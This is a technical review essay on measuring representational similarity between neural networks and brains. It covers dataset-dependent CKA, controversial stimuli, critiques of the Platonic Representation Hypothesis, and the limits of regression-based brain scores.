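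They then tested whether models with similar representations also have similar accuracy, by comparing each pair's CKA with its difference in accuracy on the same dataset. On most datasets with a single subject, such as flowers or pets, similar models had similar accuracy, and no two accurate models had very different representations. Of all 23 datasets, ImageNet had the weakest correlation, and many pairs of models were accurate but dissimilar. The correlation was also low for medical and satellite images.

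Ciernik and colleagues' explanation is that ImageNet photographs offer many clues, including backgrounds, so networks can succeed in different ways, while telling one flower from another leaves fewer options. Whatever the reason, the difference is a problem for the idea that models become more alike as they become more capable, because a researcher comparing vision models could find strong support for it on flowers and weak support on ImageNet. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds depends on the dataset.

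### Images made to separate models

When two classifiers are both almost always right on ordinary test images, those images can do little to show how they differ. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore made images on which two models give confident but different answers. To find an image that model A sees as a 3 and model B as a 7, they start with random noise and adjust the pixels to increase

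$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(3|x),\;1-p_A(7|x),\;p_B(7|x),\;1-p_B(3|x)\,\}$$

Here p_A(3|x) is the probability model A assigns to image x containing a 3. The score c is the smallest of the four terms, so it is high only when all four are. The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75. People then judged these images. Because the two models contradict each other, at least one must disagree with the human answer.

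In the first experiment, 30 people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the answers of nine models. When both models in a pair had learned only to map images to labels, their controversial images usually looked meaningless to people, even though both models classified each one as a digit with high confidence. A generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best explains the image, matched the human ratings best.

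The ranking changed on the ordinary digits, where the models trained only to map images to labels predicted human ratings better than the generative model did. Similarly, in a second experiment with seven models and small photographs of objects, a partly generative model predicted human ratings best overall, but a standard classifier did best on ordinary photographs. No model in either experiment predicted people's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

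This method compares the models' answers, not their activations, so it does not measure representational similarity directly. But it shows that models can agree on ordinary images and still differ greatly. If two networks give opposite answers for an image, their output representations of that image must differ, though their earlier layers might not.

One can object that such images are unnatural and overstate the differences. Because the search looks for disagreement, the amount it finds doesn't estimate how often the models disagree on typical images. Choosing stimuli on which models agree would bias the result in the opposite direction. A search with enough freedom to change the pixels might also find images on which two copies of one network disagree, just because they started from different random weights. Golan and colleagues used a single trained copy of each model and acknowledge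 that quirks of individual copies could affect the results. Making controversial images for pairs of copies would show how much disagreement to expect between networks of the same kind.

Golan and colleagues agree that natural images will always be a necessary test, but argue that they are not sufficient, because a flexible model can learn the right labels for the wrong reasons. When they started the search from real handwritten digits instead of noise, the generative model kept its advantage. They also suggest searching large collections of natural images for ones on which the models disagree. This seems a good compromise because the images would not be artificial, although they would still be a selected sample.

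Controversial images are good evidence that two models differ somewhere, but poor evidence of how much they differ on the images they would normally receive.

### What a claim across stimuli needs

To claim that two models are similar in general, a researcher has to specify the population of stimuli the claim covers, such as photographs of everyday objects or all natural images, and test a reasonable sample of it. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* offers methods for RSA that treat both the people and the stimuli in an experiment as random samples, so that conclusions can extend to untested people and stimuli. One common approach is to randomly resample the stimuli many times and measure how much the score varies. Golan and colleagues resampled people and images together to test differences between their models.

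Resampling images from a dataset measures only how much scores vary within that dataset. Ciernik and colleagues drew 500 random subsets of 10,000 ImageNet images and found that linear CKA between their six selected models hardly varied. The result was precise for ImageNet, but it could not show that scores would differ on other datasets. For a claim about many kinds of images, the relevant sample size is closer to the number of datasets than to the number of images, and even 23 datasets is a small sample.

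Adding more images does not remove a confound. If roundness and redness have a correlation of 0.9 in the population, the shape and color models will have a CKA of 0.81 even on a million photographs. That score may accurately describe how the two models respond to the world as it is. To find out whether the models encode the same feature, researchers have to break the correlation, for example by showing every shape in every color.

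Researchers also have to test the controls on the same stimuli as the models. An untrained network may score much higher on images with simple differences in brightness than on closely matched photographs, so a baseline from one dataset may not apply to another. Researchers can report the score and the baseline for each dataset, and say whether they claim that the level of similarity holds across stimuli or only the ranking.

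## How much of the reported convergence of text and image models depends on the reference?

The best-known universality claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and its main evidence comes from a single set of 1,024 captioned pictures. Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained with different data, goals and even types of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and text are both shadows of the same world, and a capable enough model of either learns to represent that world.

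### The argument for convergence

Huh and colleagues describe three pressures that could lead models to similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Larger models may also be more strongly biased toward simple solutions, which would narrow the options further.

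They also work out where the process would end in an idealized world. This world is a series of events, and each event has exactly one picture and one sentence. A learner sees pairs of pictures and has to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. If f is its representation, the best solution satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

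The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the two pictures, which is positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance. Because pictures and sentences correspond one to one, the same probabilities apply to the sentences. A learner trained on sentences therefore learns the same similarities, apart from the constant c. The constant cancels in the distances, so every distance is the same for both learners, and their linear CKA would be 1.

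*Reality and Practice* accepts the observed convergence but argues that the Platonic framing doesn't follow from this mathematics. The endpoint of convergence is a statistic of how often observations occur together in the data. Two models could share it because their training data have similar statistics, whether or not either model has recovered anything about the reality behind the data.

*From Plato to Aristotle* points out that the prediction is that idealized learners agree on all distances, whereas the evidence comes from shared nearest neighbors, a much weaker kind of agreement. It also analyzes a simple model in which two learners have different contrastive objectives. With enough data, they agree on the order of the distances but not on the distances themselves, so the full prediction may fail even in an idealized setting.

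### The original test

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with each other and found that models that solved more of 19 visual tasks had more similar representations. To compare vision with language, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. They averaged each language model's activations over the words of the caption, calculated mutual kNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers, and kept the highest score.

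Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. Agreement with the vision model DINOv2 rose with scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The highest agreement score was about 0.16, so the models shared, on average, between one and two of each item's ten neighbors. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap below perfect agreement is noise or a major difference.

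They had started with CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality (the kind of input, such as images or text). They give a reasonable argument for preferring neighbors, but they had also seen that the other measure gave less support. The choice of measure is therefore part of what later studies need to check, along with these other references:

| Reference | Original choice | Later change |
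|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | One fixed model at a time, often DINOv2 | Four sizes of DINOv2; DINOv3 |
| Dataset size | 1,024 pairs | Up to 15 million pairs |
| Neighborhood | 10 items, about 1% of the set | 1 item, 10 items or always 1% |
| Pairing | One caption for each image | Several captions or several images |
| Capability | Text prediction, HellaSwag, GSM8K | More tests of knowledge and reasoning |

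Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) made most of these changes in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure, but that nobody has shown that they converge on the same representation.

### More items make ten neighbors a stricter test

Koepke and colleagues first enlarged the dataset. They compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a family of language models, on up to a million Wikipedia pairs and up to 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. With 1,024 items, mutual kNN was 0.135 for k = 10 and 0.058 for k = 1. With 15 million, it fell to 0.008 and 0.001. But when they increased k with the dataset so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items, the score stayed about the same.

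Suppose two models agree on 100 equally common categories, such as dogs and churches, and on nothing finer, so each model picks an item's neighbors at random from within its category. In a set of 1,100 items, every item has exactly ten others in its category. With k = 10, both models pick all ten, and mutual kNN is 1. In a set of 15 million, each category has 150,000 items, so the two models rarely pick the same ones, and the expected score is about 0.00007. If k is instead 1% of the larger dataset, both models pick nearly the whole category, and the score is again about 1.

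When k is fixed, mutual kNN tests finer distinctions as the dataset grows. Ten neighbors are about 1% of 1,024 items but less than 0.0001% of 15 million. For this reason, *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) warns against directly comparing mutual kNN scores from datasets of different sizes.

The chance baseline also falls as the reference set grows, so agreement remains well above chance. A score of 0.135 on 1,024 items is about 14 times chance, while 0.008 on 15 million items is about 12,000 times chance. But this is weak evidence that the models share representations, because Koepke and colleagues found that most of the single-neighbor matches they examined in the largest sets were near-duplicate images that their filtering had missed.

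*From Plato to Aristotle* argues that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale. When items are packed more closely, even a small disagreement about distances can move some of them in or out of the ten nearest. Two models that agree imperfectly could therefore share fewer neighbors as the dataset grows, even if they agree on more than broad categories. This is a fair objection to using the size of the fall to measure how coarse the agreement is.

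Scale alone probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because in the same test the scores of same-modality pairs fell by at most half, while the score between vision and language with k = 1 fell by a factor of about 50. With k = 1, two OpenLLaMA models scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every size up to a million items, and two DINOv2 models scored between 0.35 and 0.45. These are easy comparisons, since models from one family share much of their training. A pair of vision models from different families scored lower, but its score was still far more stable than those of the vision-language pairs.

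Koepke and colleagues also checked several other explanations for the fall in scores. The scores still fell as the dataset grew when they chose the best layers again at each dataset size, and when they used larger models, models from other families or a vision model trained with captions. They then used Gemini, Google's AI model, to write new captions of about 500 words for the million Wikipedia images. This raised the scores, but they still fell as the dataset grew. Scores between language models and models of video or sound also fell, in tests on up to 100,000 items.

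The original study's main trend, that stronger language models agree better with DINOv2, also depended on scale. It disappeared with a million items and k = 10 nearest neighbors. When k was raised to 1% of the million items, the trend returned and looked much as it had with 1,024 items.

### Do stronger language models still agree more with vision models?

If models are converging, newer and stronger language models should continue the original trend. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, 19 from the original study and 36 more recent ones, using the original 1,024 pairs and k = 10. They fitted a straight line to the 19 older models, predicting mutual kNN from the score on a benchmark, and checked how well the line predicted the newer models. Their measure was

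$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

where a is a newer model's agreement with DINOv2, â is the line's prediction and ā is the average for the newer models. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A negative value means that the line does worse than predicting the average every time. The table gives averages over four sizes of DINOv2.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R² on the 19 older models | R² on the 36 newer models |
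|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext | Text prediction | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continued on HellaSwag and Wikitext, which are close to what language models do in training, but not on the four tests of knowledge and reasoning. When the researchers used somewhat larger groups and separated recent base models from those with further training, such as instruction tuning, the trend did not continue for either kind of model on any of the six benchmarks. The partial success on HellaSwag and Wikitext therefore seems fragile. The trend also did not continue on any benchmark under the global measures RSA and CKA, both calibrated against shuffled pairs, though CKA had shown little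 trend even among the older models.

A negative R² doesn't by itself show that agreement has stopped rising. Suppose the line predicts scores of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 for three newer models, and their real scores are 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17. R² is then −54, even though the scores rise steadily with capability. The claim of saturation depends more on the plots, where models stronger than the best of the original 19 don't agree more with DINOv2. The newer models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is only indirect evidence about stronger models released since.

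The benchmark used to compare language models is also a reference. A language model could get much better at school mathematics without changing how it represents pictures of churches, so alignment with image models that stays flat as GSM8K scores rise is weak evidence against convergence. HellaSwag, by contrast, barely separates many recent models, because they score close to the maximum.

### The captions and the fixed vision encoder

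Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, argue that the Wikipedia captions hid the trend because they are short and often describe little of what is in the picture. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on several sets of 1,024 pairs. On the Wikipedia set, agreement correlated at 0.46 with MMLU scores. On DOCCI, a set of photographs with long, careful descriptions written by people, the correlation was 0.66 with MMLU scores and 0.73 with ARC scores. Agreement did not correlate significantly with GSM8K scores.

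Herbst and colleagues conclude that the captions have to be clean and informative about the image. Length wasn't the main reason for the correlation with MMLU, which was still 0.59 after they had a language model cut the DOCCI descriptions to about a tenth of their length. On CC3M, a set with short machine-written captions, the correlation was only 0.26 and not significant.

These results weaken the claim of saturation but don't refute it. The 21 models include old ones, such as BLOOMZ and the first LLaMA, and a correlation over the whole range can be high even if the newest models have leveled off. Koepke and colleagues instead tested whether a line fitted to old models predicts new ones. Herbst and colleagues also kept to 1,024 pairs and k = 10, so their trend measures agreement on the nearest 1% of items and can't show whether agreement at a finer scale grows.

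The vision encoder may also limit how much agreement a language model can reach. Suppose DINOv2 arranges churches by their outline, while stronger language models increasingly arrange them by period and style. Agreement with DINOv2 would level off or fall, even if better vision models were starting to do the same as the language models. The hypothesis, however, concerns what happens when both kinds of model improve, and Huh and colleagues had found that better vision models agreed more with language models.

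Koepke and colleagues found the same saturation against all four sizes of DINOv2, so it isn't due to one weak encoder. But the four were trained in much the same way and could share a limit. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed encoder can cap agreement, and they leave testing text and image models that improve together to future work.

How a model is trained can matter more than its size. In the original study, CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, agreed with language models better than the other vision models did. Its agreement fell after it was fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs. A study that used only the fine-tuned CLIP would have found less convergence with the same language models.

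### When one image has many captions

The idealized argument assumes one sentence for each picture, but a real picture can be described in many ways, and a short caption fits many pictures. Koepke and colleagues tested this with two datasets, one with 12 generated images for each text prompt and one with 11 generated captions for each photograph.

They added the extra images or captions one at a time and recalculated mutual kNN between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA. With k = 10, the score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions. Repeats that occur naturally in the Wikipedia data also lowered the score.

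Most of this apparent second collapse comes from how the measure works. If a prompt about a red bicycle has 12 generated images, the ten nearest neighbors of one image are likely to come from the other 11, while the ten nearest neighbors of the prompt are prompts about other things, perhaps a blue bicycle or a motorcycle. The two lists then have almost nothing in common, even if both models represent red bicycles well.

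On the same activations, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59 as the number of images increased. A version of mutual kNN that counts everything within a fixed radius, and treats all images of one prompt as a single item, was also stable. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the fall in standard mutual kNN as a limitation of the test rather than evidence that the models disagree. The fall still means that the original scores depend on a one-to-one pairing that is rare outside prepared datasets.

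A more basic problem is that images and text contain different information. Huh and colleagues raised this objection themselves, noting that a sentence can't convey everything about watching a total eclipse and that it is unclear what picture would convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggested that agreement might rise only to a limit set by the information the two inputs share. Consistent with this, longer captions gave higher agreement in a preliminary test.

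Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data, so they expect it to persist however large the models become. They take it as evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. A weaker version, in which models converge only on what images and text have in common, could still be true.

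### How close are vision and language models to the ceiling?

If missing information were the only obstacle, sufficiently detailed captions should make a vision model and a language model agree about as closely as two vision models do. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs, using Gemini captions that ranged from one sentence to more than 1,000 words. Agreement rose with caption length at first but leveled off between 100 and 250 words.

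They then expressed the agreement between vision and language models as a share of a ceiling, the agreement between two good vision models. The share was 83–92% by CKA but only 51–58% by RSA. A reader could conclude from CKA alone that convergence is nearly complete, but from RSA that it is about half complete.

The difference arises because CKA mostly reflects the few directions with the largest variance. RSA, as used here, correlates the rank order of all the distances, and many low-variance directions affect the order of similar distances. For one pair of models, the researchers kept only the three highest-variance directions in each model, which held less than a third of the variance but supplied 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA was 0.75 with only these directions and fell to 0.55 as the researchers restored the others, while CKA fell by only 0.01.

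Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed when the researchers included the smaller directions, so those directions were not just noise. Vision models seem to arrange the finer details in one consistent way, and language models in another.

The disagreement may not be mainly within categories. When Koepke and colleagues compared photographs within one ImageNet class, such as a single breed of dog, RSA reached 77–85% of the ceiling for vision models. When they compared only class averages, RSA was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 reached by the least similar pair of vision models. By these figures, the models come about as close to the ceiling within classes as between them.

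These percentages also depend on which vision models set the ceiling. Two models from the same family had an RSA of about 0.95 with each other, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 had an RSA of about 0.82.

Herbst and colleagues used mutual kNN and added another reference, models trained to match images with text. On DOCCI and on COCO, a set of photographs with short human captions, pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. This was higher than the score between CLIP's image and text representations, but lower than the score for Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer model also trained to match images with text. Pairs of models from the same modality reached about 0.5.

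Separately trained models thus look impressive compared with CLIP, but much less so compared with a second vision model. I don't think the comparison with CLIP shows that they are better aligned in general.

CLIP is trained to place an image nearer to its own caption than to other captions, which does not require images and captions to have the same neighbors.

### Local convergence or coarse categories?

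Gröger et al. and Koepke et al. agree on much of the evidence but interpret it differently. Gröger et al. take the trend in neighbor agreement, which remained after calibration, as convergence on local relationships. Koepke et al. reply that a test using ten neighbors among 1,024 items is coarse, and that the agreement mostly reflects broad categories.

Part of this dispute is about the word "local". Looking at an item's nearest 1% of a dataset is local compared with measuring the distances between all items, but coarse compared with looking at its nearest ten out of 15 million. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, an article from EPFL, Gröger and colleagues' university, illustrates the local view with cars that cluster near other cars and animals near other animals. Koepke and colleagues could accept that example as a description of coarse categories.

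The substantive disagreement is about whether such agreement supports the original hypothesis. If convergence means models increasingly group the same kinds of things together, the evidence is fairly good at the 1% scale, though it depends on the captions and the benchmark. If it means models approach the same representation, they would also have to agree on finer distinctions, and the results on larger datasets are evidence against that.

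*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) proposes a different division. It argues that earlier comparisons mixed up two questions: whether a measure is local or global, and whether it compares which items are related or how far apart they are. Mutual kNN and CKA differ in both respects.

To separate the questions, they needed a global measure that doesn't depend on exact distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. For n items it has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs of models that Gröger and colleagues used, this score generally rose with model size, and its rank correlation with mutual kNN was 0.968.

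They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. Each shared link counts in full if the two models give it the same length, after adjusting for overall scale, and otherwise receives the weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If two lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1 but only 39% at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the average tree score fell to 35% of its original value, and a version of mutual kNN with the same weights fell to 39%. Some fall is inevitable because the weights can only lower a score. More informatively, both scores also rose less with model size as the test became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

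The global half of this conclusion is doubtful. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbor, because that is the shortest link connecting it to the rest. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that these nearest-neighbor links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. The tree score therefore mostly measures the same thing as mutual kNN with k = 1, which would explain why the two measures agree so closely. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but this sharing was not shown to increase with model size.

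Agreement on distances was also weaker when measured with mutual kNN, so the evidence does not depend on the tree. It also fits the low RSA scores that Koepke and colleagues found. But You and colleagues used the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, so poor captions could also have weakened the agreement on distances. A better test of the hypothesis would improve the vision and language models together, use a large set of images with detailed captions, and measure whether agreement rises at several neighborhood sizes.

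## If many vision models predict the same brain, are they alike?

Image networks with very different designs predict activity in the visual cortex almost equally well. The predictions come from an encoding model, a regression from a network's activations to brain responses. The networks may score alike because they have all learned the representation that the brain uses, but the regression may also give similar scores to networks that have little in common.

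### From photographs to a brain score

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, follow a typical procedure for comparing a network with a brain. An animal and a network are shown the same images, say 3,000. The network's activations at one layer are compressed to 6,862 features by random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between images. A ridge regression is fitted to predict each neuron's response from these features, and is tested on held-out images, one fifth of the set at a time. The layer's score is the median correlation between predicted and actual responses across neurons. The process is repeated for every other layer, and the best score is reported.

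The test on new images is essential because each regression has 6,862 weights but only 2,400 training images. Without a penalty on large weights, it could reproduce almost any set of training responses exactly. Choosing the best layer can also inflate the score. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing the layer on one set of videos and reporting its score on another.

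Han and colleagues scored 15 networks on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that uses recordings from macaque monkeys. Eleven were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other four were vision transformers, which use attention to combine information from different parts of the image. All 15 were trained on the same photographs, and their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.021 in visual area V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). In V1, however, networks with built-in properties of real V1 neurons did clearly better.

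Other studies found the same pattern. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, by Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, compared nine architectures on brain scans of people viewing 62 object images and found that all nine predicted activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex well. According to Höfling and colleagues, a 2024 study by Colin Conwell and others found that vastly different architectures could match the brain about equally well, and that the variety of images in a network's training had the most consistent effect on the match.

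Models with similar scores can use different features, as an older study of scene perception shows. *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models* compared three simple models of photographs. One described the patterns of light and dark, another how far away things looked, and the third which kinds of object were present. All three accurately predicted activity in three brain areas that respond to scenes. A list of objects is a different representation from a measure of distance, but the two are often correlated in photographs, where mountains tend to be far away and desks tend to be near.

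### Replacing the brain with a known network

Han and colleagues asked whether these methods would find the right model if it were among the candidates. Nobody can check this with a real brain, so they used a network of known design in its place. They tested six architectures:

| Network | Main design feature |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet-18 | Convolution |
| CORnet-S | Convolution with recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network |
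| ViT-B/32 | Attention |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Layers that alternately combine information within and across patches of the image |

The researchers used each network in turn as the target and compared how well all six architectures predicted it. The correct candidate usually had the same architecture and training data as the target but a different random initialization. For MLP-Mixer, it had the same weights as the target. They sampled 3,000 units from each target layer and used 3,200 images of synthetic objects from Brain-Score.

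These conditions were much easier than those of a brain study. The correct architecture was always among the candidates, and the target's responses contained no noise. Recordings of single neurons usually cover a few hundred cells, while V1 alone has about 35 million. Han and colleagues estimate that sampling the networks as sparsely would leave between 1 and 200 units per layer.

Regression identified the correct architecture for most target layers, but it chose the wrong one for several layers of VGG11, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S. For example, it identified ResNet-18 as CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections. ResNet-18 has none, but the same result from a real brain would have suggested that the brain has them. Kar and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2019, when they argued for recurrent connections in the visual system partly because recurrent networks predicted neurons better. At several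 layers, moreover, wrong architectures did not score significantly lower than the correct one.

Linear CKA did better, giving the correct architecture the highest score for every target that Han and colleagues tested with it, although some other architectures came close. When they used all of a layer's units instead of 3,000, the correct architecture generally won by a significant margin.

They used the ordinary form of CKA, which Murphy and colleagues consider unreliable when units outnumber images. However, the inflated baseline probably doesn't explain the correct identifications, because it would favor the candidate with the highest effective dimension whatever the target was, and the winner changed with the target. CKA more likely did well for the same reason it matches layers across retrained copies of a network, which is that the copies share their directions of largest variance.

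### Stimuli and broader questions of design

To measure how clearly a test picked out the correct architecture, Han and colleagues used an identifiability index:

$$\frac{s_{\text{correct}}-\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{correct}}+\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Here, s is the score of the correct architecture and s̄ is the average score of the wrong ones. If the correct architecture scores 0.6 and the others average 0.5, the index is 0.09. An index of 0 means the test does not distinguish the correct architecture from the wrong ones on average.

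The index was higher for synthetic objects, ImageNet photographs and web images than for texture and noise images. It also rose with the depth of the target layer. It was as high for web images as for the ImageNet photographs the networks had trained on, and often higher. For texture and noise images it was lower even at early layers, although Brain-Score uses these images to test the early visual areas V1 and V2. Part of the difference may be due to sample size, because there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 of each other kind.

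Neuroscientists often want to answer a broader question, such as whether the visual cortex works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three new targets, and left the target's exact architecture out of the candidates. They then counted the target layers at which the two groups' scores did not differ significantly:

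| Target | Undecided layers, CKA | Undecided layers, regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-34 (convolutional) | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 7 | 1 |

CKA left 15 layers undecided and regression left 10, so CKA's advantage did not carry over to this question. Scores varied so much within each group that a study with only one or two networks of each kind could easily reach the wrong answer.

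AlexNet predicted the monkeys' brains about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, or slightly better, and other networks showed the same pattern. Yet the second AlexNet must resemble the first more than a monkey's brain does, because it has the same design and training. If a correct model would score no higher than AlexNet already does, a high brain score is weak evidence that a model is correct, and a higher score may not mean a better model.

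The comparison is rough, because the recorded neurons and the sampled units are different kinds of target, and Brain-Score uses a somewhat different regression method. The neurons may also be easier to predict than the units. If their responses to these images depend mostly on a few simple properties that any trained network encodes, every network will predict them well. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) found some support for this in the same IT recordings. Much of the networks' success came from the backgrounds of the images, although the benchmark is supposed to measure how the brain recognizes objects.

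### A simulated fish with known wiring

An image classifier is a poor substitute for a brain, so later researchers have looked for more realistic tests. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) notes that Schütt and colleagues correctly identified areas of the cortex from realistic brain data, using RSA without fitted weights. But according to the paper, no earlier work resolves the concern that comparisons go wrong when researchers fit networks flexibly to noisy data.

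*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) uses a simulated zebrafish larva that swims in response to moving stripes. The researchers modeled a 36-unit part of its neural circuit and know every connection in it. They had an AI system write and revise programs that predict the units' activity, keeping those with the lowest error. They trained the programs on three combinations of motion shown to the two eyes and held back a fourth for a final test.

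In a second search, the AI system also received a wiring diagram that showed which connections exist, but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. The table compares the best program from each search. Activity runs from 0 to 1, and the last row shows the error in the connections each program implies.

| | Without wiring diagram | With wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
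| Prediction error, new motion | 0.140 | 0.00027 |
| Error in connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |

The program found without the diagram was almost perfect on familiar motion, but its error on the new motion was about 2,800 times as large. In the fish, an area called the late pretectum takes its input from an earlier area, but the program relied heavily on connections within the late pretectum that do not exist. The program found with the diagram recovered the correct pattern of excitation and inhibition.

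Choosing the program with the lowest test error on familiar motion meant choosing one that did much worse on new motion than most programs with similar test error. Among the 50 best programs from the search without the diagram, the median error on new motion was 0.008.

This test differs from a vision encoding study because the programs learned directly from neural activity, without earlier training on images. But it shows that a program can predict held-out data accurately without having the right mechanism, even when there is no noise and every unit is recorded. It also suggests that a better check is to fit the regression on one kind of image and test it on another. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* points out that brain studies often take both sets of images from the same domain, such as photographs of natural objects.

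### Why regression evens out the scores

Networks that share few features can get the same brain score, because regression can ignore any feature that the neurons do not reflect. Suppose the recorded neurons respond only to size and brightness, and networks P and Q each encode these two features plus 98 of their own. Suppose also that all the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

With enough images, both networks get a perfect brain score. Linear CKA, which also counts the unrelated features, is 0.14 between each network and the neurons and 0.02 between the two networks.

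Having more features also gives the regression more to choose from, so it is more likely that some combination will fit. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out when this helps. They divide a network's activations into principal directions, where λᵢ measures the variance along direction i. The alignment Wᵢ is the share of the neural response that varies along the same direction. The expected error on new images is then

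$$E=\sum_i W_i\,\frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{1}{(p\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}$$

where p is the number of training images, and κ and γ depend on p, the variances and the ridge penalty. The fraction shrinks as pλᵢ grows, so the regression learns directions of large variance from few images and needs many more for the others. A network can do well because the neural responses lie along its largest directions. It can also do well because it has enough variance in many directions for the regression to learn most of what it needs. The brain score alone does not distinguish these cases.

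Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on 516 layers from 32 networks. Its predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in the measured error for V4 and IT, and 90% for V1 and V2. They then described each layer's error by its radius R, which measures the overall size of the errors in the different directions, and its dimension D, which is roughly the number of directions that contribute. The total error is R√D, so a network with large errors in a few directions (R = 0.2, D = 4) can have the same total error, 0.4, as one with small errors in many directions (R = 0.04, D = 100).

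Real networks with similar errors did differ in this way. For example, a standard ResNet-50 and one trained to resist small changes to its input predicted V2, V4 and IT about equally well, but the robust network's error was concentrated in fewer directions. Canatar and colleagues had expected more variety, but the networks all fell within a limited range of R and D, so they may be somewhat more alike than the theory requires.

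The formula also implies that a ranking can depend on the number of training images. A network whose useful features have small variance may rank low with 500 images and high with 5,000.

### Is a high score just a matter of dimension?

Some researchers suspect that networks get high brain scores mainly because their activations vary in many directions. The best-known example comes from navigation research on grid cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal reaches any of a set of points arranged in a triangular lattice. An earlier study had found that networks trained to track their position explained nearly as much of the activity in the mouse brain area containing these cells as activity from other mice did.

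Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 such networks for *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). Most learned to track position, but few developed units that resembled grid cells, and those that did needed specific design choices unrelated to the task. Real grid cells also come in groups with different spacings, while the networks almost always produced only one spacing. This kind of model therefore scored highly while lacking some of the neurons' best-known properties.

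To explain this, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the published scores of several types of recurrent network with the effective dimension of their activity. Types with a higher dimension had higher scores. The team called this evidence preliminary but noted that two other groups later found similar results for macaque vision and human hearing.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues argue in *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?* (2024) that the search for higher scores is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. In their view, the field has mostly rediscovered general properties of linear regression.

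The results of Canatar and colleagues don't fully support this. In their data, effective dimension correlated poorly with prediction error. They also combined the variances λᵢ of a trained ResNet-50 with the alignments Wᵢ of an untrained one, and vice versa, and calculated how well each combination would predict IT. The trained network's alignments lowered the error with either set of variances, while its variances made little difference. Training seems to have helped by turning the network's directions toward those of the neural responses, an effect that a theory based only on dimension does not predict.

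Training also improved the prediction of V2 and V4, but an untrained network predicted V1 almost as well as a trained one. High scores for V1 are therefore weak evidence that networks have learned the same thing. For later areas, the networks seem to learn something relevant to the brain, though this could be a small part of what each network represents.

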